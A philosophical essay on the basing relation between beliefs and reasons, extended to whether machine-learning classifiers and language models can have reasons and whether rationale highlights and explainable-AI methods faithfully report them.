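According to a simple counterfactual theory, a person's belief is based on a reason if and only if she would not have held the belief without that reason. This fails when someone bases a belief on two reasons, either of which would have been enough. She would still hold the belief if either reason were taken away, so the theory implies that she believes for neither.

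Marshall Swain's theory allows for such backups. It counts a belief's actual causes as bases, along with any reason that would have caused the belief if those causes had been absent and the person had still had both the reason and the belief. For the lawyer, we imagine that he believes in his client's innocence without the cards. His desire to see the client guilty, which would otherwise have prevented this belief, must then not be preventing it, and the argument would have persuaded him. Swain can therefore agree with Lehrer that the belief is based on the argument.

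Joseph Tolliver objects that Swain's theory can reverse the direction of someone's reasoning. A student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. If she had never taken the measurement but still had both beliefs, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that she already bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, even though she actually inferred the period from the length. A defender could rule out imagined situations in which the student makes new inferences, but would then need a principled way to say which changes are allowed.

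### What the believer takes to be a reason

On a doxastic theory, a belief is based on a reason if the believer thinks that it is a good reason for the belief. This fits the lawyer, who recognises that the argument is sound, but it fits less well with the case of Ezekiel, a cult member who accepts whatever his leader tells him. When the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel agrees. The theory then implies that all his other beliefs, including those about what he had for breakfast, are based on his belief in God, which is hard to accept.

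Blake-Turner gives a more ordinary example. Chun remembers taking a long drive yesterday after filling up the car, and today notices that the fuel gauge reads half full. Chun may recognise that the gauge reading is evidence of the drive and still believe the drive happened only because of the memory. Davidson's argument therefore applies to belief too, since a person can regard something as a good reason for a belief without holding the belief because of it.

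Critics also object that doxastic theories require too much thought. A child playing hide-and-seek can reason from an abandoned bicycle to a hiding place without having the concept of a premise. Bondy and Carter reply that young children ask and answer "why" questions, so they know what it is to believe something for a good or bad reason even if they lack the vocabulary. *Epistemic Reasons II* proposes the weaker requirement that the believer treat something as a reason, just as a cat can treat a mouse as prey without having the concept of prey.

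An action can meet both a causal condition and a doxastic one without being done for the reason in question. Neta changes the climber case so that the climber also regards his want as justifying what his hand did. He still didn't let go for that reason if this view is a separate mistake, or was caused by the same attack of nerves that loosened his hold. Neta concludes that the reason must explain the action, and must do so because the agent treats it as justifying the action.

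### Dispositions

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, summarises the dispositional theory as the view that you base a belief on a reason if you are disposed to revise or give up the belief when you lose the reason. Other versions keep a causal condition and use dispositions to distinguish normal causal chains from deviant ones. Blake-Turner illustrates this with two people who have each drafted a scathing email. Aidan sends his because it will feel good to tell off the recipients. Diana doesn't intend to send hers, but the same thought makes her finger tremble on the mouse, which sends the email. Aidan's click, unlike Diana's, manifests a disposition to treat the good feeling as a reason. He would typically cite it if asked, and would not send the email if he learned that doing so would bring no satisfaction.

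Something can have a disposition and behave accordingly without manifesting it. Ernest Sosa imagines a fragile vase that shatters when it hits the floor, but only because a demon zaps it at that moment, so its fragility isn't what breaks it. Critics point out that we now have to distinguish real manifestations from cases like this one, and that doing so looks very much like the original problem. Defenders can answer that the distinction applies to vases as well as to people, so basing at least becomes an instance of something more general.

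The choice of disposition also matters. John Turri's theory requires a reason to cause a belief in a way that manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. That excludes the case of a man whose belief that his lettuce has wilted causes him, through a neural malfunction, to keep believing that a football team will win twelve games. *Epistemic Reasons II* objects that a bad connection can be a settled part of someone's character. A person may be unable to stop one consideration from influencing her view of another, even though she is fully convinced that the two are unrelated, and it would be odd to call the first her reason.

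Dispositional theories also weaken Davidson's argument. If a disposition can pick out the reason for which someone acted, causation may not be needed to pick it out. Blake-Turner mentions this possibility but leaves it open.

### Whether a brain process can be a basis

People are not aware of most of the processing that produces their beliefs. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, argues that such processing, considered purely as physical activity in the brain, cannot properly base a belief. Proper basing, in his sense, requires a reason that both justifies the belief and causes it because it is a good reason. He gives four arguments:

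- Reasons have content and stand in logical relations to conclusions, whereas sodium ions entering a neuron do not.
- People can in principle discover their own reasons by reflection, but they cannot find the relevant groups of neurons that way.
- People can revise their reasons by thinking about them, but they cannot directly adjust the timing of a neuron.
- A belief that comes from a tumour, a drug or a neuroscientist's implant is badly based even if the person happens to have good evidence for it, because something other than that evidence caused it. Ordinary brain processing is not a justifying reason either, so the same verdict applies.

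The fourth argument is the least convincing. When a tumour causes a belief, the person's evidence does not, but ordinary brain processing may be how her evidence has its effect. Moore accepts that brain processes may realise reasons, or even be identical with them, as long as the reasons cause the belief in virtue of being good reasons. He also allows for unconscious reasons, provided that the person could become aware of them. His conclusion is therefore compatible with a physical account of how people come to believe things for reasons. It excludes only beliefs whose causes can be described only in physical terms.

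*Epistemic Reasons II* defends a larger role for processing below the level of the person. When you look at a square and believe that it is square, a process hidden from you leads from the appearance to the belief, without any inference from premises. You still believe it because of how it looks, and the look is your reason. Moore limits his discussion to beliefs that people infer from other beliefs, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Both hold that the person must be in a position to recognise the reason, but they differ over how much of the route from the reason to the belief may be hidden.

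### The film review as an analogy

Suppose someone claims that a rationale model labelled our film review "positive" for the reason that the reviewer called the acting superb. A label is not a belief, but we can treat it as one by analogy and ask what would have to be true for the claim to hold under each theory.

Encoding, in which the selection itself carries the answer, can closely resemble a deviant chain. Suppose the word-counting model kept three words of praise to signal "positive" and two words of complaint to signal "negative". For our review, the selector passes on "acting is superb" and the classifier outputs "positive". The praise supports the label and helped to cause it, just as the climber's want gave him a reason for the movement it caused. But the praise led to the output through its word count, as the want moved the climber's hand by making him nervous. The classifier would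 also output "positive" for the three words "acting is dreadful".

A causal theorist would therefore need to show that the content of the words makes a difference both to whether the selector keeps them and to how the classifier responds. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" in the excerpt exposes the counting classifier, but it doesn't expose a dominant selector, such as the one that decided on the basis of "Iran" and passed "disappointed" to the classifier, because that classifier does respond to the word it receives. McCain's restriction to direct causes makes this problem worse. If we treat the classifier as a single step, the excerpt is the only direct cause of the output, so "disappointed" counts as the basis and "Iran" does not. The bottleneck argument reaches the same conclusion, which leaves out the selector's decision just as McCain's theory leaves out Sally's first premise.

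On the simple counterfactual theory, the praise for the acting is not a basis for the label if, without that praise, an honest selector would have passed on "ending moved me" and led to the same label. On Swain's theory, the praise for the acting is a basis because it actually caused the label. But the praise for the ending is also a basis on this theory, because it would have caused the label if the praise for the acting had not, so the highlight would show only one of two bases.

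A doxastic theory would require something in the model to represent "acting is superb" as support for "positive". The selector's probability of keeping those words comes closest, but a high probability shows only that training favoured keeping them. The counting model's selector would also give them a high probability.

A dispositional theory requires a pattern across many reviews. Praise for the acting should make "positive" more likely, but not when something else in the review cancels it, as in "Nobody could say the acting is superb". The classifier can't have this disposition on its own, because it receives "nobody" only if the selector keeps it. The disposition would have to belong to the selector and classifier together, and a single highlight is very little evidence of it.

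The analogy fails in two ways. First, the climber loses his grip by accident but could also let go on purpose, so we can contrast the accident with the normal route from his reasons to his actions. A code is a stable result of training and may be the only route the model has. We call it deviant because the designers didn't want it. Second, the climber has his want and his belief whether his hand opens by accident or on purpose, so the only question is how they caused it to open. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can have reasons at all, and removing the code from a rationale model would not settle that.

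## Whether a machine-learning model can have reasons of its own

People who work in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of AI systems, often talk as if their methods reveal a system's reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether they can. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses whether we should model such explanations on explanatory reasons or on motivating reasons. That the word "superb" raised a classifier's score may explain why our film review came out as "positive". Saying that the classifier answered "positive" for the reason that the acting is superb is a further claim.

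### Predicting a system by treating it as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its material. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw's moving parts. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given them.

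Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. We can predict its next move far more easily by assuming that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules than by studying the flow of electrons or millions of lines of code. We then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to least wise, and the computer will probably play one of the top few. Dennett calls anything we can predict usefully and extensively in this way an intentional system, and he has applied the stance even to clams and thermostats.

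*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that explanations of this kind attribute to an agent a set of options and some way of choosing among them. This suits a chess program, which compares possible moves, but is less suited to a review classifier, because the classifier's only options are two labels and its only goal is to output the right one.

### When a belief-desire explanation is enough

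Critics of explainable AI complain that its explanations are often incomplete and sometimes don't match the system's actual computation. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, replies that for one important purpose this often doesn't matter. The purpose is to assess whether a decision was justified. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine takes over a decision from a person, we should hold it to the same standard of explanation unless we have a special reason not to.
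2. We usually assess people's decisions from short explanations that cite beliefs and desires.
3. These explanations work because they are brief enough to understand and let us predict what the decision-maker would do in other cases.
4. We can explain the outputs of neural networks in a way that is equally brief and predictive.
5. Such an explanation is therefore often enough for assessing a network's decision, even if it is neither complete nor faithful to the computation.

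When a town council bans tall buildings, we explain the decision by its wish to protect the area's recreational facilities and its belief that the ban will help, without asking to scan the councillors' brains. Zerilli adds that a brain is at least as hard to understand as a neural network, so the network's complexity doesn't justify demanding more of it.

Zerilli's main example is a network that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. It passes 80 facts about each prisoner through three layers of 10, 40 and 4 artificial neurons. The facts play the role of beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations the network learned in training play the role of beliefs about crime. Suppose it has learned that three things, and nothing else, make a prisoner high-risk: being over 21 with an offence rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, having a long record, or behaving badly. We can then predict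 that the network will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender as low-risk if the offence is rated 7. The network's "desire" is to assign a risk score, which Zerilli admits is rather trivial.

He thinks we can speak of a network's "beliefs" because something in our explanation of the network plays the role that a belief plays in our explanation of a person. He does not claim that the network literally has beliefs, but he doesn't regard the word as a mere metaphor either. For example, LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, showed that an image classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in them. In belief-desire form, the classifier "believed" that snow indicates a wolf and that this picture contained snow. This description lets anyone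 who knows that snow isn't a feature of wolves reject the classification as unjustified without examining the network's weights.

For a prediction to count as successful, Zerilli requires accuracy well above chance and no worse than that of people's explanations of their own decisions. But features of a case are often correlated, so an explanation can predict well while citing the wrong one. In Zerilli's example, a model uses age and criminal history, but its explanation cites race. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a more troubling case, in which the system relies on ethnicity and the explanation cites age.

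Suppose a system scores prisoners by ethnicity and ignores age, but scoring by age would give the same result for 90 out of 100 prisoners. An explanation that cites age then predicts 90 scores correctly. A prisoner who suspects discrimination needs to know about the other ten. Zerilli can reply that he also requires correct predictions for inputs the system has not encountered before. If we entered the same prisoner with a different age, the explanation would predict a change in the score that doesn't occur. This stronger test makes his argument more convincing, but an explanation can pass it only by correctly identifying which features affect the score, and that already requires a good deal of faithfulness.

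Zerilli also says that we can take a network's "reasons" in good faith because such systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. But a highlight can mislead the reader without any motive to deceive. Training can produce a dominant selector, which bases its decision on the word "Iran" but passes along "disappointed" as the highlight.

He accepts that some situations call for a deeper explanation, such as when the belief-desire explanation doesn't predict reliably. Another is when a system is so simple that its output hardly resembles a decision, though such systems are usually easy to explain in full. Engineers also need to know how a system works to repair or improve it. Sometimes we know what the system relied on but not what to make of it. One medical system picked up a positive correlation between having asthma and recovering from pneumonia. This is probably because doctors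 treat patients with asthma more aggressively, and a doctor has to know this before she can judge a recommendation based on the correlation. For other strange correlations, nobody has found such an explanation, and even a detailed account of the network would leave a reviewer unsure whether to accept its recommendation.

### Answering for a recommendation

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the person who acts on a system's output. In their example, a human resources manager called Herbert makes hiring decisions with the help of a system that ranks applicants. The system is biased and gives a low rank to April, who is a Black woman. Herbert has good grounds to trust the system, so he rejects her. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against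 her. Baum and colleagues compare him to someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. They argue that explanations can make people like Herbert responsible for what they do:

1. A person is responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the descriptions that matter, such as "discriminating against April".
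2. If an opaque system disagrees with her, and her own reasons are good but not conclusive, she often can't tell which of them is right. She then lacks this knowledge.
3. If she knew which considerations led to the recommendation and how the system weighed them, she could resolve the disagreement.
4. Those considerations can count as the system's motivating reasons.
5. Explanations that give the system's reasons are therefore especially well suited to making people responsible for decisions that they base on AI recommendations.

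In the fuller version of the case, Herbert has read the applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system places her in the top ten but not the top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he wouldn't know which choice would achieve that.

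Baum and colleagues argue that disagreements between Herbert and the system matter even if they are rare, because a second opinion is useful precisely when it differs from the first. If Herbert can rely on the system only when it agrees with him, the company gains nothing by having both. Baum and colleagues concede that he could follow whichever of the two has the better record. But records are hard to establish in hiring, since nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, and the two records might be equally good.

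It is less clear that Herbert's ignorance frees him from responsibility. In the fuller version of the example, he knows that systems like this can have hidden biases, and we often blame people for risks they knowingly take, such as overtaking on a blind bend. Still, he would decide better if he knew what the ranking was based on, so the practical case for explanations doesn't depend on whether he is responsible.

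### What a reason explanation has to contain

To resolve the disagreement, Herbert has to find out whether he and the system differ about the facts, for example if he has overestimated April's experience, or only about what the facts support. Baum and colleagues illustrate the second case with a bribe. Suppose both Herbert and the system have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system no longer counts Yale in April's favour, and it counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor moral integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that Yale no longer counts, but he thinks the bribe is a reason to hire April because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

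Herbert would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school, but not what role the bribe played. Suppose April's other merits are worth 4 points, Yale is worth 3, and an applicant needs 6 points for the shortlist. One system cancels the points for Yale because of the bribe, leaving April with 4. Another keeps those points but deducts 2 for the bribe, leaving her with 5. Both reject her, and both would have given her 7 points without the bribe, so the same counterfactual explanation is true of both. But if another applicant has 7 points from other merits and her mother's bribe failed to get her into Yale, the first system shortlists her with 7 points and the second rejects her with 5.

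A reason explanation in this sense must therefore state what counted for the recommendation, what counted against it, what cancelled or weakened something else, and how much weight each consideration had. A rationale does not give these roles or weights. If a selector keeps all seven words of "Nobody could say the acting is superb", the highlight marks "nobody" and "superb" in the same way, although "nobody" reverses the force of "superb". The reader has to infer the roles, and the classifier may have treated the words differently.

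The explanation also has to be true. If the hiring system decides on ethnicity but reports that April has too little experience, Herbert may check her experience, find the objection reasonable and reject her, believing he has acted fairly. Baum and colleagues therefore require the explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the output. But they acknowledge that a network's processing may be inaccessible to us, too complicated to grasp, or not a reasoning process at all. They propose building a simpler system that behaves like the original for similar inputs, much as LIME does, and attributing reasons to that system. This faces the same difficulty as Zerilli's account. If the simpler system matches the original only on ordinary applicants, it may cite experience where the original relied on ethnicity. Their argument gives good grounds for wanting true reason explanations,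 but it doesn't show that we can get them.

### Reasons without awareness

Baum and colleagues apply the term "motivating reason" to systems by using it in a functional sense. A person's motivating reason is what counts in favour of an action in her eyes, even if it is false. For example, she may eat spinach because she believes it is rich in iron, though it isn't. Baum and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent be aware of anything. On their account, a piece of information is a system's motivating reason if it plays the right kind of role in producing the output. A system "reasons", in this thin sense, if it is reliably disposed to give certain recommendations when it has certain information.

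This standard is easy to meet. The word-counting classifier is reliably disposed to output "positive" when it receives a one-word input, so the number of words could count as its reason. Baum and colleagues need not regard this as a problem, since they want explanations to expose systems that respond to irrelevant considerations. But the standard then does little to distinguish a system's reasons from the other causes of its output. Anyone who doubts that the classifier takes the number of words to favour "positive" can ask what the functional role adds to the causal role.

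*The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later paper by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the stronger claim that it can be appropriate to explain an AI system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. The argument starts from the premise that people rely on these systems because the systems perform well. Baum and colleagues' earlier paper suggests one way to develop this. A system that recommends good applicants in a wide range of situations doesn't do so by luck, so it must be responding to facts that really favour those applicants. A sceptic can accept this and still describe the response in causal terms, since a good thermometer also responds to the right facts in a wide range of situations.

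### The objection that there are no reasons to report

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both Zerilli's position and that of Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits:

1. On causal and dispositional theories, the states that produce a decision must ground a normative attitude, such as taking something to count in favour of the decision.
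2. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.
3. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker takes something to matter, and answer them accurately. The decision-maker must also have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.
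4. Black-box models and the methods that explain them do not meet these conditions.
5. Other kinds of explanation, such as causal explanation, therefore describe the output of explainable AI better.

The causal and dispositional theories are related to the accounts of the basing relation that philosophers apply to people. Here Graff's argument is a challenge rather than a proof, because "unclear how" doesn't mean "impossible". Baum and colleagues could answer that taking something to favour a decision is just being disposed to respond to it in the right way, but they would need to say which way is right. The parole network increases a prisoner's score when the offence is more serious, but it would have the same disposition if it had no information about what an offence is, or if the column contained shoe sizes with the same values. It is hard to see this disposition as an attitude about what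 counts in favour of what.

The condition about further questions is even harder for a classifier to meet. If a judge says she gave a long sentence because the offence was serious, we can ask why that matters to her, and she may mention public safety or what the victim deserves. If we ask why seriousness affects the parole network's output, we can only answer that serious offences were correlated with reoffending in the training data, and the concern for public safety belongs to the people who commissioned the network.

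Zerilli could reply that he never claimed the network has reasons in this full sense. He needs only a brief, predictive explanation, and he allows that one without any talk of beliefs could work equally well. The wolf example supports him, because "snow in the background led the network to answer 'wolf'" is enough for us to reject the classification. But this also supports Graff, because if the causal statement serves the same purpose, we can drop the belief-desire form without loss and avoid the false expectations and possible over-reliance that Graff fears from it. The objection is more serious for Baum and colleagues, because Herbert wants to know what counted for April, what counted against her and what cancelled what. Even so, we could describe those roles as causal patterns in the ranking, as the arithmetic with the points does, without saying that the system took anything to favour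 anything.

### Systems that can answer "why"

A language model can answer further questions at any length. If we ask why it labelled our review "positive", it may cite the acting. If we ask why the acting matters, it may say that people who enjoy the performances usually enjoy the film. Graff's condition is that the answers be accurate, though, and producing them is not enough. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers first train such models to predict text and then tune them, partly on responses that people have ranked. A model trained like this can be expected to say sensible things about acting whether or not the acting affected its label. (Tests of whether written reasoning matches the process behind an answer are a subject of their own.)

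The fact that a language model was trained to predict the next word also doesn't show that it can't have concerns or beliefs. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores later tuning. But they also warn against inferring an ability from good performance, since a model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. To test whether a model has an ability, they recommend controlled experiments with new material and interventions on the model's internal states. In one study they cite, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal states, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using the information.

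We could test for a recognisable concern in a similar way. Suppose a language model says it labelled a review "positive" because the reviewer praised the acting, and that praise matters because it shows what the reviewer thought. We then tell the model that the reviewer copied "acting is superb" from the film poster. If the model is concerned with what the reviewer thought, the phrase should stop influencing the label. It should still influence the label if we say instead that the reviewer wrote it on a train. A model that got many unfamiliar cases like these right, and gave matching explanations, would be much closer to meeting the interpretative condition than the parole network is, though a single conversation would provide very little evidence.

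Before we can ask for a system's reasons, we also need to know what its output means, because a reason for saying something is a reason for saying that particular thing. *Making AI Intelligible* makes this point about AI systems in general. This may seem easy for a language model, which produces full sentences, but an ordinary classifier outputs only a number that its designers have labelled "positive".

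### Living up to a stated reason

Zerilli's argument assumes that people's explanations of their own decisions are not much better than a machine's. He and his co-authors had defended this view in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), which reviews evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent. Peters calls this the equal opacity argument. Its best-known support comes from experiments on choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most participants didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

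Peters accepts the findings but thinks they leave something out. When people state a reason, they commit themselves to it, and they tend to adjust their later thoughts and actions to fit. His argument has these steps:

1. People who give a reason for a decision take on a commitment to think and act accordingly.
2. They often live up to it, partly because others criticise them if they don't.
3. A stated reason can therefore become a real influence on later decisions, even if it had no influence on the original one.
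4. Tools that explain AI systems have no such effect on the systems they explain.
5. People's explanations can therefore sometimes be more transparent than explanations of AI systems, and the equal opacity argument fails.

When participants in follow-up studies chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had given reasons for. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement and then misled some of them about which position they had taken. Many didn't notice, and their changed attitude lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for it.

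These results show that people stick to a choice they have defended. They are weaker evidence that the reason people give begins to guide their behaviour. Someone who says she chose a face for its smile may keep choosing that face without caring more about smiles in general. Peters supports the claim about reasons mostly by observing that people criticise inconsistency, yet such criticism is fairly rare, as it would also be if nobody kept track of whether people acted on their stated reasons. Peters says he knows of no study comparing how well people's explanations and AI explanations predict later decisions.

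Self-regulation also doesn't help the person affected by the original decision. Suppose Herbert rejects April because of a bias he is unaware of, but says he rejected her because she lacks experience. If he then starts to judge everyone by experience, his explanation becomes a good guide to his next decision but remains false about April's rejection. Peters acknowledges that a commitment can't alter the past, and this limits how much his argument can help someone who wants to contest a decision.

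The claim about AI explanations is convincing for tools such as LIME. LIME describes a classifier without changing it. Peters adds that changing the classifier to match the description would often defeat the purpose of using a complex model, which is that it is more accurate than simple rules. If the explanation determined the classifier's rules, we could use the explanation alone. A rationale model differs a little, because the highlight is the classifier's input and affects its output. But highlighting "acting is superb" once doesn't commit the selector to treating praise for acting the same way later.

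In *Living with Uncertainty*, a later reply to another philosopher, Peters (2024) argues that explainable AI can still provide publicly available reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs. This is a separate aim from reporting what led the system to produce them.

### What would show that a model regulates itself

Unlike LIME, a language model takes each word it generates as part of the input for the next, so a reason it has stated can influence its later answers in the same conversation. The question is whether the stated reason influences those answers in the way a commitment would.

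An experiment could use 100 reviews that praise the acting and condemn the ending. Suppose a language model labels 50 of them "positive". In fresh conversations, it then labels a different mixed review and explains that the acting matters most before labelling the 100 again. If it now labels 80 of them "positive", its stated reason predicts its labels better than before. As in the choice-blindness studies, the experimenters could also replace the model's first answer with the opposite one, ask for a reason, and check whether later labels fit the reason it makes up.

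The rise from 50 to 80 might have a simpler explanation, since language models respond to any text in their input. The experimenters should therefore include conversations in which the same sentence about acting is a stranger's remark. If the model again labels about 80 reviews "positive", the text had its effect without the model treating the reason as its own. This distinction matters for Peters's comparison with people, who hold themselves to their own reasons but not to everything they overhear, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the labels.

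Commitments also show in how someone handles a conflict. If a model's label doesn't fit its stated reason, the model should correct the label or withdraw the reason, preferably without a prompt. A withdrawn reason should stop influencing later labels, even though its words are still in the conversation. This effect should last through rewording and unrelated questions. A new conversation is a harder test because the input no longer includes the earlier statement. Unless the developers store that statement or train the model on it, the model has no earlier commitment to keep, whereas other people can hold Herbert to what he said last week.

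Work on related capacities suggests that researchers can study such questions experimentally. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable for its actions if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, and sets out empirically testable conditions for having such commitments. On the AITEC podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses his work on whether language models have internal states that resemble intentions. He looks for marks such as planning and commitment, and finds that current models resemble agents with intentions in some respects but fall short in others.

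Peters also contrasts how people and networks come to make opaque judgements. A doctor's snap judgement may be opaque to her now, but it can be the product of years in which she learned explicit reasons and absorbed them until they became habit. A network, he argues, has no such history because it found its correlations largely on its own. Language models complicate this contrast because developers tune them on examples and rankings that reflect human norms, so their habits have a partly social origin. But a model could learn from those rankings to produce answers that people approve of without learning to decide on the grounds given in those answers.

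## What readers take a rationale to show, and whether it justifies the prediction

A highlight shows that a model selected certain words. Readers usually also assume a purpose behind the selection, whether or not the model has anything like purposes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes the best-known evidence of this habit, a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen and asked what was happening. The participants described the shapes as if they were people, with intentions, emotions and personalities.

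### What produced the decision and what it was for

Jacovi and Goldberg use this research to separate two parts of explaining behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that produced a decision, and social attribution assigns an intent to those events, meaning the beliefs and goals behind them. Someone who notices that a translation program always makes "doctor" masculine may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

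In our film review example, the selector blanked out ten words and the classifier computed "positive" from the other three. A reader may add to this causal account that the model was summarising the review or defending a verdict it had already reached.

Marked text leaves plenty of room for such additions. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, note that people mark definitions, passages they might forget, unclear sentences to come back to, and claims they disagree with. They also cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which explanations led both students of AI and people without that training to attribute human-like minds to AI systems. The effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language.

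Readers also fill in what an explanation leaves out. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. The car speeds up, hits a bump and crashes into a wall. A full account covers how the software represented the sign, what led it to do so (the debris), and what contributed to the crash independently (the bump). A highlight on "superb" shows at most one part of the input that affected the system. Readers supply the representation themselves by assuming that the system took the word as praise, which is wrong for a classifier that only counts words.

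Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require an explanation method to be aligned as well as faithful. A method is faithful if it gives accurate causal information, and aligned if the model also behaves in line with the intent that readers attribute to the model. Their example is a type of network that answers questions by assembling named components. If a component called "count" does something other than count, a diagram of the components accurately shows which parts ran but misleads anyone who reads the names. Designers control the causal chain but not what readers assume, so Jacovi and Goldberg want them to identify the behaviour readers expect and then constrain the model to it.

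Jacovi and colleagues later proposed a more lenient standard, under which an explanation succeeds if further observations don't contradict the reader's picture of the system. Faithfulness helps but is not strictly necessary. Whether an explanation succeeds then depends on how thoroughly someone checks the system, and ordinary reviews may never expose a dominant selector. Jacovi and colleagues recommend interactive explanations that let people change the suggested causes and see what happens, but a reader of the Iran review would also have to think of changing a word outside the highlight.

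### Summary or evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone could make about highlighted words. Two describe failures, in which either the mask alone is enough for the classifier, as in a Trojan explanation, or the words explain nothing. The other six are reasonable for a reader to assume and fall into two groups. On the summary reading, the model condensed the review before any prediction was made, like an assistant preparing notes for a manager. On the evidence reading, the model made its prediction first and then selected words to support it. The table lists the six claims and shows how each can fail when the selector has been trained on the task.

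| Claim about the highlighted words | Reading | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| They support the decision | Evidence | In a code, "A" can stand for "positive" |
| The model selected them after deciding | Evidence | In the advertised design, selection comes first |
| They are enough for making the decision | Both | "Disappointed" may be enough only because the selector has already settled on "negative" |
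| The model selected them irrespective of the decision | Summary | The selector may pick words to produce a particular label |
| The model selected them before deciding | Summary | A hidden decision may come before the selection |
| They include all the information behind the decision | Summary | "Iran" can be missing |

The failures in the table all arise because the selector can infer the label itself. A model described as selecting and then predicting can therefore end up predicting, selecting, and predicting again. A particular model's highlights may still be a genuine summary, but a reader cannot be sure of this from the model's design or the highlights themselves.

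Jacovi and Goldberg think that readers could rightly take a model's rationale as a summary if its selector had no access to the task. No model met this condition when they wrote. Even FRESH, which trains its parts separately, starts from a network trained on the labels. It is also unclear what such a selector should keep. A general summary of a film review might keep the plot and omit the reviewer's verdict, but a selector instructed to find signs of whether the reviewer liked the film already has most of what it needs to predict the verdict.

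Selecting first also tends to reduce accuracy. In results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, Lei and colleagues' method made between 7 and 160 per cent more errors than a comparable model that read the full text, depending on the task. FRESH made between 0 and 90 per cent more. These figures are relative, so a rise from 5 errors in 100 to 8 counts as 60 per cent. People can point to the grounds for a judgement without judging any worse, presumably because they read everything before they decide.

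### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy, predict-select-verify, follows the human order. With c for a classifier that can take either a full text or an excerpt, the procedure is:

1. Compute the label from the whole text, c(x).
2. Select a mask h for which the same classifier repeats its decision, so that c(h ⊙ x) = c(x).

For our film review, the classifier receives all thirteen words and outputs "positive". Suppose the selector first proposes "A slow start". The classifier outputs "negative" for those words, so the proposal fails. The selector then proposes "acting is superb", and the classifier outputs "positive" again, so the user sees that phrase highlighted.

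The classifier makes its decision before any selection, so the selector can't have caused it. This rules out dominant selectors and hidden codes and establishes the three claims in the evidence reading. The label also comes from the full text, so selection can't make it less accurate.

However, many masks can pass the check. If the classifier tends to predict "positive" when it has little evidence, even a mask that keeps only "and the" can pass. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Feng and colleagues, who removed words from texts step by step and found that surprisingly few remaining words could still produce the original prediction. They also concede that the single word "nice" from a long product review would probably be useless as evidence, even under their procedure.

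One way to get more informative highlights is to start from what the user expected. She names the label she expected and marks the words she thinks support it. If the classifier doesn't predict her label from those words, it links them to a different label than she does. If it does, a program searches for the fewest words that, added to her highlight, restore the original label. These added words are enough to outweigh her evidence.

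They tried an automatic version on a news story with the headline "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", which the classifier had labeled science and technology instead of business. The classifier correctly predicted "business" when given only the body of the article, but adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the error. This finding is more useful to a developer than a list of technical-sounding words.

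Even so, passing the check does not show that the highlighted words affected the original decision. Imagine a classifier that has learned two rules. If a review mentions Iceland, it outputs "positive". Otherwise it goes by whether the writer sounds pleased. It receives this review:

> Shot in Iceland, and I laughed from start to finish.

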